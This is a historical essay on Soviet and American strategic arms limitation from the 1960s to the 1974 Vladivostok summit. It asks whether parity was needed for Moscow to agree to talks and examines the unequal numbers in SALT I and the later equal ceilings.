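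An exchange in the autumn of 1968 shows how much both sides cared about equality. In September Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, gave Dobrynin a statement of principles for the talks. The Soviet government accepted them almost word for word but proposed some additions, including that limits should give neither side a military advantage and should assure "equal security" for both. The Defense Department wanted to drop "equal", fearing that it might commit the United States to equal numbers in one or more areas. But Washington had already accepted the idea of equality in a 1961 joint statement on disarmament, so the officials rephrased the addition as "security should be assured equally for both sides".

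Brezhnev later stated both parts of the Soviet position publicly. In April 1970 he declared that the Soviet Union had forces able to deter any aggressor, and that it would increase them in response to any attempt to gain superiority over it. In March 1971 he told a party congress that the talks could succeed only if both sides' security received equal consideration and neither side sought unilateral advantages. These statements show the terms on which he wanted a treaty, but they are weaker evidence of why his government agreed to talk in 1968, because by 1970 parity was also convenient to claim.

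Memoirs such as Dobrynin's *In Confidence* raise a similar problem. Dobrynin took part in the exchanges and described Glassboro, but he published the book in the 1990s, when he knew how SALT had turned out. His statements to American officials in 1966 are better evidence of Soviet policy at the time, and he was already expressing interest in limits when parity was still years away.

Morriss makes the broadest case, in a master's thesis covering Russian and Soviet policy from 1899 to 1987. He weighs six explanations: relative military strength, economic pressure, domestic politics, propaganda, fear of nuclear war, and China. For each leader, he asks whether the government stayed out of negotiations, negotiated without meaning to agree, negotiated seriously, or signed an agreement. He concludes that parity is necessary for a meaningful agreement but not enough, because leaders also need the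 political will to reach one. He argues that a militarily inferior Soviet Union will tend to negotiate while it builds up its strength.

That describes 1968 fairly well. As a general rule, however, it depends on a measure of parity that changes from treaty to treaty. For the SALT agreements, Morriss counts delivery vehicles. For the 1963 test ban, which he mistakenly calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he finds parity in explosive power, yet his own table lists 7,500 megatons for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union in 1964. He may mean that both countries could make very powerful bombs, but by that loose standard the Soviet Union had parity long before it was willing to accept limits on missiles.

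His longer history also includes cases that fit the rule poorly. At the Hague conference of 1899, a militarily weak Russia sponsored bans on expanding bullets and poison gas, and the other major powers except the United States accepted them. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than 1,400 warheads and the United States 400, so the treaty itself created the parity. Excluding the Hague bans as too minor to be "meaningful" would require a definition of meaningful that does not already depend on parity.

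### What else had changed

Politics explains part of the delay. According to the State Department, Soviet leaders held up arms talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. That matches what Kosygin said at Glassboro, although neither conflict was over when he accepted a year later. By then tensions in the Middle East had eased somewhat and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was finished. Many countries without nuclear weapons had complained that the treaty required them to forgo such weapons while the superpowers went on arming. The finished treaty obliged its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, and announcing talks on the day it opened for signature helped both superpowers answer the complaint. This may well explain the date, but the Soviet government could have made a vaguer promise, as it had often done before.

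**Satellites.** The American offer of January 1967 relied on satellites instead of the inspectors who had made the 1964 freeze so unattractive to Moscow. If the obstacle had been purely technical, this would have removed it, yet Moscow did not answer Thompson's message of March. Satellites were therefore not enough to bring about talks, but they may have been necessary, because Kosygin agreed only after the United States had stopped insisting on inspectors. The Joint Chiefs and the CIA had reservations about relying on American intelligence alone. In August 1968 American officials still planned to ask for some direct observation, but were prepared to do without it for the limits they had in mind.

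By 1967 McNamara doubted that anyone could give nuclear superiority a useful meaning. In his September speech he still claimed it for the United States in deliverable megatonnage, over the arms control agency's objections, but he acknowledged that the Soviet Union could inflict unacceptable damage. The State Department group advised officials to avoid the words "superiority" and "parity" and call American forces sufficient. Another official, Foy Kohler, went further that September with a draft proposal that the United States cut its ICBM launchers to the Soviet number if the Soviet Union reduced its combined total of submarine and medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers to 656.

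Nobody took formal action on Kohler's draft, and in April 1968 the Joint Chiefs still insisted that any agreement must preserve overall American superiority in numbers. The proposal Johnson approved that August would have frozen land-based launchers and missile submarines but left out bombers and MIRVs, where the United States was ahead. So Moscow had an American assurance that limits would not lock in an advantage, but no guarantee of equal terms. The American attitude had changed partly because of the Soviet build-up. McNamara had to accept mutual deterrence because Soviet missiles could now survive an American attack.

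**ABM and MIRVs.** A large American ABM system could have undone much of what the Soviet Union had gained. Defense Department analysts, whose estimates the State Department study reproduces, imagined a war in 1976 in which the United States struck Soviet military targets first and the Soviet Union retaliated against cities:

| American defence | Soviet response | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 120 million |
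| Light system, as approved | None | 90 million |
| Largest system considered | None | 10 million |
| Largest system considered | MIRVs and decoys | 40 million |
| Largest system considered | MIRVs, decoys and 550 mobile missiles | 90 million |

The estimates assume that the defence would work roughly as planned, which many scientists doubted. But a cautious Soviet planner might have assumed the same, and restoring even three-quarters of the original retaliation would have required three expensive programmes. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason to discuss defences before the United States built more of them. Dobrynin first expressed interest in December 1966, just after McNamara's ABM announcement. Parity was then too distant to explain his interest.

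Kosygin's statements are evidence against this explanation. In February 1967 he told a news conference in London that a defensive system was not a cause of the arms race, and at Glassboro he still objected to McNamara's case against ABM. His view may have changed after Washington announced Sentinel, but that was a light system, which threatened Soviet retaliation far less than a large one would have.

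The State Department group expected MIRVs to worry Moscow more. Accurate MIRVs could cancel much of the protection the Soviet Union had gained by spreading its missiles among separate silos. Yet the Soviet messages of 1967 and 1968, as the arms control agency describes them, referred to offensive and defensive weapons in general and did not single out MIRVs.

The MIRV programme also suggests a different reason for the timing. A trailing state might bargain when it expects its relative position to be near its peak, whether or not it has reached parity. By 1968 the Soviet Union had closed much of the gap in launchers but could expect the United States to gain a new lead in warheads from 1970. Under the earlier formula, the balance it could hope to achieve by building was becoming less attractive. The Soviet Union was due to reach parity in launchers and its peak relative strength at roughly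 the same time, so its decision fits either explanation.

Arms were a heavy burden on the Soviet economy. Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for American studies, wrote in 1971 that their cost made it hard to solve "many acute economic and social problems". His institute's memoranda to the Communist Party leadership defended arms control on both economic and strategic grounds. The State Department group estimated that over the following decade Soviet output would grow by 4.8 percent a year with high military spending, or 61 percent in total, and by 5.4 percent a year with low spending, or 70 percent in total.

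The group called the burden "quite bearable" and thought the real danger was a rush of several weapons programmes at once. Cost made limits more attractive, but it had also done so in 1964, and Soviet leaders had responded by building faster. By the CIA estimates that Morriss cites, Soviet military spending rose by 15 percent in 1968, 6 percent in 1969 and 1.1 percent in 1970. This slowdown could reflect a decision to economise, or the end of the most expensive phase of a build-up that had achieved its purpose.

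Moscow had an interest in keeping Washington and Beijing apart, and Morriss notes that SALT began soon after the serious border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969. That fighting may have made Soviet leaders keener to negotiate, but they had already agreed to talk in 1968. Hostility between the two countries went back to about 1960, so it was also present when Moscow was refusing. China had also tested a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, less than a week before Kosygin put Johnson off at Glassboro.

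**Recognition.** Bilateral talks on the most powerful weapons would show that the United States accepted the Soviet Union as an equal. Morriss argues that Moscow wanted the symbols of parity as well as the substance, and the dispute over "equal security" supports this. But if Soviet leaders had wanted recognition above all, they could have had it sooner. They were willing to wait in 1967, when Johnson was practically pleading for a meeting, and again in late 1968, when a summit would have helped repair their standing after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Recognition probably mattered more as part of what they expected from a treaty than as a reason to start talking in June 1968.

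### Separating the causes

March 1967 and June 1968 make a more useful comparison than 1964 and 1968, because less changed between them. On both occasions the United States was willing to rely on satellites, to discuss offence and defence together, and to say that it was not seeking an advantage. Moscow ignored the first offer and accepted the second. In between, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from roughly half the American total to about four-fifths.

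This is the strongest evidence that the military balance mattered, but it does not separate the balance's effect from that of other changes. By the time of the second offer, the Sentinel decision had also been made, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was complete, and more was known about MIRVs. Americans at the time gave different explanations for Moscow's reply. A 1968 broadcast script, published as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), gives most of the credit to McNamara and his September speech.

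Soviet documents could help show which explanation is right. The most useful would be the Politburo's discussion of Thompson's message in March 1967, Kosygin's instructions for Glassboro, and the Defence Ministry's advice before he accepted in June 1968. If Soviet leaders were waiting for parity, the 1967 papers should contain arguments for finishing the missile programme first. If American programmes prompted the decision, the later papers should contain extensive discussion of Sentinel and MIRVs and forecasts of a worsening balance. Economic planners' requests to move money out of missile production would support the cost explanation, especially if the military had opposed talks.

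Some Soviet records are open. The Wilson Center's *Directives for the USSR Delegation to the XXIII Session* (1968) reproduces instructions for Soviet diplomats at the United Nations, and the same collection includes Kosygin's letter to Johnson of 18 August 1968 about a date for the talks. But instructions to diplomats and letters to a rival leader mostly show what a government wanted others to hear. American officials at the time had little else to go on. The CIA's *Politics in the Soviet Politburo and the Czech Crisis* (1968) opens with a warning that it is a "speculative essay" on differences within the leadership. The State Department group doubted that the leadership had stable camps for and against military spending.

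Even complete minutes would establish only why Moscow acted as it did in 1968. Calling parity a necessary condition means claiming that a trailing state will never accept limits without it. Japan's acceptance of 60 percent in 1922 is a counterexample, which is enough to disprove that claim. Cases that fit the claim support it only weakly. Suppose parity made no difference and each year brought a one-in-ten chance of a strategic arms agreement. The eight years from 1964 to 1971 would still pass without one 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows that a long wait followed by a treaty near parity could easily be a coincidence.

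Whether the Soviet Union needed parity first depends on how parity is measured and on whether the step in question is agreeing to talk or signing limits. Moscow agreed to talk when it had fewer than half as many total launchers as the United States, so equality in launchers was not necessary for that step. It might still have been necessary for signing limits on those launchers, which Soviet leaders did not have to decide on until 1972.

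## 1969–1972: SALT I and its unequal numbers

When negotiators met in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many ICBM launchers as the United States. Agreeing on limits took another two and a half years, partly because the two sides disagreed about which weapons to count. Moscow's definition of "strategic" included American forward-based systems but excluded the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. In a 1971 report to Congress, available from the University of Groningen as *SALT Issues for the Future*, Nixon conceded that many offensive systems "could be construed as strategic", but he wanted to start with ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers.

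The effect of any equal ceiling would have depended on whose definition of a strategic weapon was used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side had 2,000 intercontinental weapons and the United States also had 500 forward-based aircraft. A common ceiling of 2,000 would require no American cuts under the US definition, but the United States would have to cut 500 weapons under the Soviet definition, which counted the aircraft.

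American proposals in 1970 left these aircraft out. One of them, the "Vienna Option", put American weapons in Europe in the same non-strategic category as the Soviet missiles facing them. James Graham Wilson describes it in *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of his biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks. *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave's (1972) testimony to a Senate committee, cited press reports that an American proposal of 4 August 1970 would have set equal ceilings at about the existing levels.

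Moscow was not interested, although it was then level or slightly ahead in ICBM launchers. Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation, concluded that the Soviet Union did not want equality. But the Soviets were still behind in total delivery vehicles, and they did not consider a ceiling equal if it ignored American aircraft in Europe. Drawing level in ICBM launchers, the most visible category, was not enough to produce an agreement.

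In December 1970 Moscow proposed limiting ABM systems first and offensive weapons later. That would have let it keep adding about 200 ICBM launchers a year while the United States gave up its ABM system, Safeguard. Nixon and Kissinger regarded Safeguard as their main leverage over the Soviet build-up and refused to give it up without limits on offensive weapons.

Kissinger broke the deadlock by going around the American negotiators. *Nixon and Arms Control*, by Garrity and Mahan, uses Nixon's secret recordings and other evidence to recount the private offer Kissinger made to Dobrynin on 9 January 1971. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM launchers while the two sides worked on offensive limits. Dobrynin reported the Politburo's agreement in principle in February, and the governments announced the plan on 20 May. The secretary of state, William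 Rogers, and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, learned of it the day before the announcement.

A freeze on certain classes of launcher avoided the dispute because it needed no common definition of "strategic". The Soviet Union agreed to leave forward-based systems for later. The agreement also left out heavy bombers because, according to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), a set of talking points attributed to Kissinger's office, Moscow would not separate them from the American aircraft in Europe. Neither government gave up its position, since the agreement stated that its terms did not prejudice later talks.

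### Equal limits on defences

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the ABM Treaty, set identical limits for both countries, banning nationwide defences and allowing each country two sites, one around its capital and one at an ICBM field. The treaty text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library allows up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at the ICBM site, within a radius of 150 kilometres. A State Department summary gives the same limits for the site around the capital, for a total of 200 interceptors on each side.

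The two governments also agreed to keep the sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, according to a statement reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). The distance made it harder to join the sites into a larger regional defence. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be in danger.

These limits did a great deal to protect the ability to retaliate. A Poseidon submarine had 16 missiles with about ten warheads each, so two submarines carried about 320 warheads, more than all the interceptors the Soviet Union was allowed to deploy. The limits also eased the pressure to deploy more missiles in response to defences, a concern that the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* describes.

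*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, describes how the Pentagon's position on missile defence changed with the mood in Congress. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, first wanted a larger American share, with a dozen sites. After the first phase of Safeguard survived in the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, he favoured strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the level of defence Congress would fund. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side, and Moscow immediately accepted low limits in principle.

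By 1971 Laird thought Congress might fund four sites, so the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. American negotiators later lowered the ratio to two to one. For most of a year, Soviet negotiators insisted on equal numbers, until Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else.

This is good evidence that the Soviet Union cared about equal terms, but those terms also suited its military interests. It could keep the system it already had around Moscow, while the United States could not deploy its more advanced technology on a large scale.

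### A freeze at different levels

The other agreement, the Interim Agreement, froze missile launchers for five years. Article I bans the construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and an agreed statement lets each side finish those it was already building. Later accounts often give the limits on ICBM launchers as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but neither number appears in the text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes as *Interim Agreement*.

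The United States had 1,054 launchers in service and none under construction. The figure of 1,618 was an American estimate of Soviet launchers, both finished and unfinished, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, an official account republished by FAS. The agreement did not require Moscow to declare its own total.

A protocol does give numbers for submarines, allowing the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The starting levels were 656 and 740, again including launchers under construction. Each country could exceed its starting level only by retiring older launchers, so adding 950 to 1,618 generally overstates the total the Soviet Union could have.

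| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| At the starting levels | 1,054 + 656 = 1,710 | 1,618 + 740 = 2,358 |
| If old ICBMs make way for submarine missiles | 1,000 + 710 = 1,710 | 1,408 + 950 = 2,358 |

Secondary sources differ on the figures. The OSD Historical Office gives the American submarine limit as 744 instead of 710, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* gives the Soviet total as 2,348.

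The freeze let the Soviet Union finish the missile launchers it was already building. By Norris and colleagues' count, it had 1,918 launchers in service at the end of 1971, 12 percent more than the United States, and completing the others could increase that lead to 38 percent. The two countries were almost level in total delivery vehicles only because the United States had more bombers and many Soviet launchers were unfinished.

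The agreement let both sides modernise their missiles within some limits on size. Neither could convert a launcher for a light or older ICBM into one for a modern heavy ICBM such as the SS-9, or enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. If that limit applied to both width and depth, a silo's volume could still grow by about half (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The Soviet delegation refused to define a heavy missile, and the agreement did not cover mobile ICBMs, so the American delegation could only record its own view on both points.

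### What offset the Soviet lead

The American advantage in MIRVs mattered most. By the briefing notes' figures, the MIRV programme would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100. That fits a force of 550 missiles with three warheads each and 450 with one. Some Soviet missiles carried several warheads too, but could not aim them at separate targets. So for land-based missiles in 1972, the comparison looks like this:

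| Land-based missiles | United States | Soviet Union | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | Soviet Union, by 54% |
| Separate targets they could attack | About 2,100 | About 1,618 | United States, by 30% |

The table counts the completed Minuteman programme and Soviet silos, so it shows what each side could expect from its 1972 plans. The American figure would be higher still if the 2,100 excludes the 54 Titans.

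Refitting submarine missiles could close the gap with even fewer launchers. The Soviet Union had 2,358 launchers to the American 1,710, a lead of 648. Replacing a missile that could attack one target with a Poseidon that could attack ten added nine targets per submarine tube, so refitting 72 tubes, the number on four and a half submarines, would add 648. This count leaves out warhead size. A Poseidon warhead could destroy part of a city but was too small and inaccurate to destroy a silo reliably, whereas the SS-9's was large enough to raise concern for the Minuteman force.

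The briefing notes list about 450 American B-52s and 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Both figures are somewhat higher than those of Norris and colleagues. Adding these bombers to the missile launchers reduces the Soviet lead from 38 to 18 percent. The United States also planned to equip about 280 of its B-52s to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each. The ABM Treaty did not limit the air defences these bombers would face.

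American submarines could use bases at Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain, which were much closer to their patrol areas than ports at home. The United States kept about half its submarines at sea, while the Soviet Union kept at most 15 percent. Even if the Soviet Union had reached its ceiling of 950 launchers, it would normally have had about 140 on patrol, compared with about 328 for the United States. In a long crisis, however, the Soviet Union could have sent more submarines to sea.

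The Soviet chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, treated these bases as a reason for the higher Soviet ceiling. On 17 May 1972, he said the submarine limits "only partially" made up for the imbalance in deployment. He would accept up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies combined. Of these, 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American, leaving nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies exceeded their existing programmes, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build more.

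Smith rejected this reasoning on 24 May, and both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. So the Soviet Union formally presented part of its numerical lead as compensation for weapons and bases that SALT had left out, while the United States never accepted that it owed any.

A more accurate warhead can be much smaller and still destroy a silo. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so halving the typical miss distance has about the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. This is why American planners could accept smaller missiles. But the Soviet Union was free to improve its accuracy too, and the improvement would be worth more on a heavy missile.

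### The freezes of 1964 and 1972

The Soviet Union thus accepted a freeze eight years after it had refused one, but on very different terms.

| | Proposal of 1964 | Interim Agreement of 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance it would preserve | American lead of 6 to 1 in delivery vehicles | Soviet lead of about 1.4 to 1 in missile launchers |
| Offensive weapons covered | Long- and medium-range missiles and bombers | ICBM and submarine-launched missile launchers only |
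| New missile types | Banned | Allowed, with restrictions on heavy ICBMs |
| ABM systems | Frozen at existing numbers | Limited equally by a separate treaty |
| Verification | Foreign inspectors at factories and launches | Satellites and other national means |

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, treats the first row as the most important. He argues that Soviet leaders, especially after the Cuban missile crisis, would not accept an agreement that locked in an American lead in numbers. The change in the ratio was large enough to explain the change in policy. But the changes in the other rows also removed objections, some of them unrelated to how many launchers each side had.

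The 1972 agreements relied for verification on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and prohibited both interference with them and deliberate concealment. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Dropping on-site inspections therefore made a limit on launchers practical, but a limit on MIRVs (multiple warheads carried by one missile) much harder.

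The dispute over MIRVs is a partial test of parity, because the two sides were roughly level in ICBM launchers at the time. In 1970 the United States proposed restricting MIRV testing and deployment, with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused inspectors and offered limits on production and deployment instead. A test ban would have stopped the Soviet programme before it had a working weapon, while the United States was about to deploy its first MIRVs. Banning production would have been fairer to the Soviet Union, but nobody could have checked compliance without inspectors.

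So even after Moscow had caught up in launchers, it still refused to accept inspectors or to freeze a technology in which it was behind. An agreement that combined the launcher numbers of 1972 with the other terms of 1964 would probably have failed, because a ban on new missile types would have left the United States with MIRVs and the Soviet Union without them.

A simpler explanation for the timing is that governments may accept a freeze when their own building programme is nearly over, whatever the other side has. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze when it had already planned most of the force it wanted. In 1972 the Soviet Union accepted one that allowed it to finish the launchers it was building. The briefing notes include a line to this effect: "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". If so, Moscow gave up little by signing, and its signature is weaker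 evidence of what parity made it willing to sacrifice.

### Who got the better terms

Maurer sees SALT I as competitive arms control, the use of limits to steer a rivalry towards one's own strengths. The agreement capped launchers, which stopped the Soviet Union from answering better American missiles by building more of its own. It left MIRVs and accuracy, where the United States led, almost unrestricted. Rough equality in numbers also helped American leaders present such terms as fair.

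Maurer cites what officials said in private. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Laird later assured Nixon that the United States could stay ahead under SALT I by making Minuteman more accurate "at a very small price". The Pentagon also insisted on keeping the right to test ABM systems, and on a withdrawal clause in case better technology or a friendlier Congress made a large missile defence possible.

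These documents show that officials saw the advantage and wanted to keep it, but they are weaker evidence that it was the main purpose of the agreement. Garrity and Mahan write that Nixon and Kissinger used SALT mainly to improve relations with Moscow and gain influence over Soviet policy elsewhere. The tapes also show how badly Nixon wanted the public credit. Wilson goes further, arguing that the two men did not care about the details as long as they had a deal before the 1972 election.

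Nixon also had few alternatives. Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard, and the earliest date for a new missile submarine was 1978, according to the notes. He could have signed much the same agreement whether he had a clever competitive strategy or was making the best of a weak position. The ABM bargaining supports Maurer's argument better than the freeze does, because there the Pentagon pressed for advantages that Nixon eventually gave up.

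Leaving MIRVs unrestricted may have been unwise, even if it was deliberate. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, calls it Nixon and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". The American lead depended on a technology that was likely to spread to the Soviet Union, whose larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads. Nitze had made this point to Nixon in November 1969, but he still opposed giving up MIRVs, warning that without them the Soviet Union might have a three-to-one advantage in throw-weight.

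Nitze wanted a permanent agreement that would reduce the Soviet advantage in heavy missiles. His plan allowed each side 500 ICBM launchers, with no missile larger than 50 cubic metres, and 1,300 other strategic weapons. He thought an interim agreement would waste American leverage, because once it was signed, Congress would lose interest in funding Safeguard and new missiles, and Moscow would have less reason to give up its SS-9s in the next round. He regarded the ABM Treaty as a modest gain and reluctantly agreed to testify for the administration. His plan would have required far larger Soviet cuts than any Moscow had shown interest in, so holding out probably would not have produced it.

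Van Cleave told the Senate committee in July 1972 that the agreements "give up too much". When the talks began, the Soviet Union had about 1,040 ICBM launchers and had just started deploying modern missile submarines. The agreement allowed it more than 1,600 ICBM launchers and at least 740 submarine launchers. In his view, the United States had traded away Safeguard, and with it most ways to protect its silos, "for a doubling of the threat".

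The doubling was real, but most of it happened during the talks and not because of the agreement. The administration therefore argued that the right comparison was with what the Soviet Union would have had in 1977 without the agreement. The briefing notes projected 80 to 85 modern Soviet submarines with more than 1,000 launchers, while the agreement permitted 62 submarines and 950 launchers. By Van Cleave's account, officials also predicted 1,000 more ICBM launchers, which matches the recent rate of 200 a year. He objected that the same officials had long expected Soviet construction to level off, and that their forecast assumed no American response. The second objection is weaker for the next few years, since the United States had no new offensive missile ready to build in quantity.

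The administration's argument makes sense under the formula for a trailing state. The United States was now behind in missile launchers. It accepted an unequal limit because it expected to fall further behind without one, and because its MIRVs and bombers made the inequality tolerable. This is a partial counterexample to the idea that only equality makes limits acceptable, though the United States had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union and was hardly a trailing state overall.

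The value of the bargain depended on how long those advantages lasted. The launcher limits would run until 1977, but the Soviet Union could have MIRVs before then. The Senate approved the agreement but demanded that the next one give the United States equal numbers.

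## 1972–1979: equal ceilings at Vladivostok and in SALT II

This demand came from Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who was liberal on domestic policy but supported large defence budgets. His amendment asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. It became law on 30 September 1972 as part of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), the joint resolution that approved the Interim Agreement.

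American senators now demanded equality, as Soviet diplomats had in the 1960s when they objected to limits that would preserve an American lead. The senators objected to a Soviet lead in launchers, even though the United States was far ahead in warheads.

The amendment was only a request, but the next agreement was to be a treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to the OSD Historical Office, senior officials regarded Jackson as the key figure. Nixon let him choose the Joint Chiefs' representative on the SALT delegation, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny.

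### What "essential equivalence" meant

Schlesinger made "essential equivalence" famous, but officials were using the phrase before he became defence secretary in July 1973. On 18 November 1972 the White House instructed its negotiators to seek a permanent agreement "based on essential equivalence in central strategic systems". These systems were ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, so the phrase already excluded forward-based aircraft. The Pentagon's history does not identify who drafted the instruction, and someone may have used the phrase earlier.

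Officials agreed on the term "essential equivalence" more easily than on its meaning. The 1972 instruction required equal ICBM numbers and equal overall throw-weight. In May 1973 the deputy defence secretary, William Clements, defined it as equal aggregates plus equal rights to ICBMs and to heavy missiles. Schlesinger cared most about throw-weight, but told colleagues they need not be "meticulous" about matching it. A 1974 article in the Congressional Record described a looser standard, under which the two forces could differ as long as the differences did not all favour the Soviet Union.

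In 1973 Kissinger asked whether equality meant equal ability to strike first, equal ability to strike second, equal numbers of launchers and warheads, or equal ability to destroy the other society. The United States could be ahead by one test and behind by another, so what it should ask for depended largely on which test it chose.

### Two ways to balance unlike forces

One approach was to allow the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more missiles with MIRVs, so that one inequality offset the other. The alternative was an equal aggregate, which gave each side the same total and let it choose its own mix within that total.

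Kissinger leaned towards offsets because they fitted the forces the two countries were building. The American programme of the mid-1970s came to 1,976 delivery vehicles: 1,000 ICBMs, 496 Poseidon missiles, 240 Trident missiles (Poseidon's successor) and 240 B-1 bombers. The Soviet Union had about 2,500. Equality at the Soviet level would have allowed the United States hundreds of delivery vehicles it did not plan to build, and Kissinger doubted Congress would pay for them.

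The Pentagon preferred equal aggregates, "even at the 2500 level", to an agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers. At a Pentagon breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger asked about accepting a Soviet lead in launchers in exchange for an American lead in MIRVed launchers. Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" unless the missiles also had accuracy and throw-weight. Poseidon's small warheads, for example, could not destroy Soviet silos.

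In the winter of 1973–74, an interagency panel worked out a third formula, which would equalise the throw-weight of the missiles that carried MIRVs. Schlesinger used the panel's work to campaign for limits on throw-weight. One version set the limit at 1.3 million pounds, the total for the planned force of 550 Minuteman IIIs. The heavy Soviet SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, had about eight times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III, so fitting MIRVs to about 69 SS-18s (550 ÷ 8) would have used up the whole Soviet allowance. This limit would have done a great deal to protect American silos, but Moscow understandably turned down equal MIRVed throw-weight at the summit of June and July 1974.

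The negotiations over MIRVs are a useful test of what a trailing state will accept. The Soviet Union first tested a MIRV in August 1973 and had barely begun to deploy them by the end of 1974. In about eighteen months it received three kinds of offer:

| American offer | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1973: freeze on MIRVed ICBMs | About 350 | None | No counter-offer for five months |
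| June 1974: unequal limits on MIRVed missiles until 1979 | 1,100 | 700 | Rejected |
| November 1974: equal limits on MIRVed missiles by 1985 | 1,320 | 1,320 | Accepted |

The offers differed in other ways, and Nixon was weeks from resignation when he made the second. Even so, the Soviet Union accepted a limit on MIRVs while it was far behind in them. It did not need parity first, because the limit gave it the right and the time to catch up. In the earlier formula, a high equal ceiling makes a limit more valuable to the trailing state, which can count on the balance it is allowed to reach, not just the current one.

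### Vladivostok, November 1974

The bargain began in October 1974, when Brezhnev offered Kissinger ten-year limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. The difference was to compensate for British and French submarine missiles. Brezhnev would let the treaty give the United States 2,400 as well, if the president promised in a letter to keep to 2,200 until the end of 1985.

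Kissinger told the new president, Gerald Ford, that the extra 200 would give Moscow no meaningful strategic advantage, but that Ford might suffer politically for accepting them. So in November Washington proposed equal ceilings that would take effect after 1983. Until then, the United States would stay at 2,200 launchers and the Soviet Union at 1,120 MIRVed missiles. After that, both could have up to 2,400 launchers, 1,320 of them with MIRVs. The American programme already included 1,286 MIRVed missiles (550 Minuteman IIIs, 496 Poseidons and 240 Tridents), so the 1,320 ceiling would hardly constrain it.

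Ford and Brezhnev met at a sanatorium near Vladivostok on 23 November. Ford began by telling him that anything other than equivalence "would be politically impossible in the United States". The State Department's minutes then record an exchange suggesting that the American side was the one that needed equality. Brezhnev asked about a deal with permanent differences in both launchers and MIRVs, which would have left the Soviet Union with fewer MIRVed missiles until 1985. Kissinger answered that "from the strategic standpoint of the United States I would personally prefer it". He said that with equal numbers, the last 200 American weapons would be old B-52s and Polaris submarines of little use against the Soviet Union.

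Ford agreed with Kissinger on the substance but could not win support for it. He said that public opinion and Congress insisted on equal final figures, and that opponents could use an unequal agreement to elect an administration less committed to détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers. Brezhnev had already said that he had talked with many Americans "except, of course, Jackson".

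Gromyko objected that Soviet leaders would face questions too, about American bases in Europe, nuclear-armed ships in the Mediterranean, and the British and French forces. Ford offered to stop using the base at Rota in Spain for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983. After more discussion, Brezhnev left the room, then returned and proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, with no interim difference. Either side could reach these levels at any time after 1977.

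Moscow thereby gave up two long-standing claims. It dropped the extra 200 launchers, a step Gromyko called "an enormous concession on our part", and it accepted a limit that did not count forward-based systems. Before the meeting, Brezhnev had agreed in principle to leave those systems aside, though he kept bringing them up. The promise about Rota was the only direct compensation he got.

Kissinger admitted privately that the Soviet complaint had substance. At a National Security Council meeting on 2 December, he said the forward-based systems could do great damage to the Soviet Union in a first strike, though they might be worth little in a second. Schlesinger interrupted to say he hoped Kissinger would "not use that argument publicly."

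The minutes contain only hints of the political trouble the deal caused Brezhnev at home. General Mikhail Kozlov of the Soviet staff spent part of the first session drawing diagrams of silos for him, but did not attend the smaller session where Brezhnev agreed to equal numbers. Brezhnev told Ford that in his country the military could not determine policy, and added, "The military always want as much as they can get." These remarks suggest that he expected resistance, but do not show that there was a quarrel. The minutes also do not record whom he talked to, if anyone, while he was out of the room.

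The two sides had agreed on the two totals but not on sublimits. The United States had suggested caps of 250 new bombers, 288 missiles on Trident submarines and 180 new heavy ICBMs. By the end of the first evening, Ford was willing to drop the cap on heavy ICBMs in return for freedom to arm bombers as he liked. Brezhnev asked how anyone could count an aircraft with ten missiles as one weapon.

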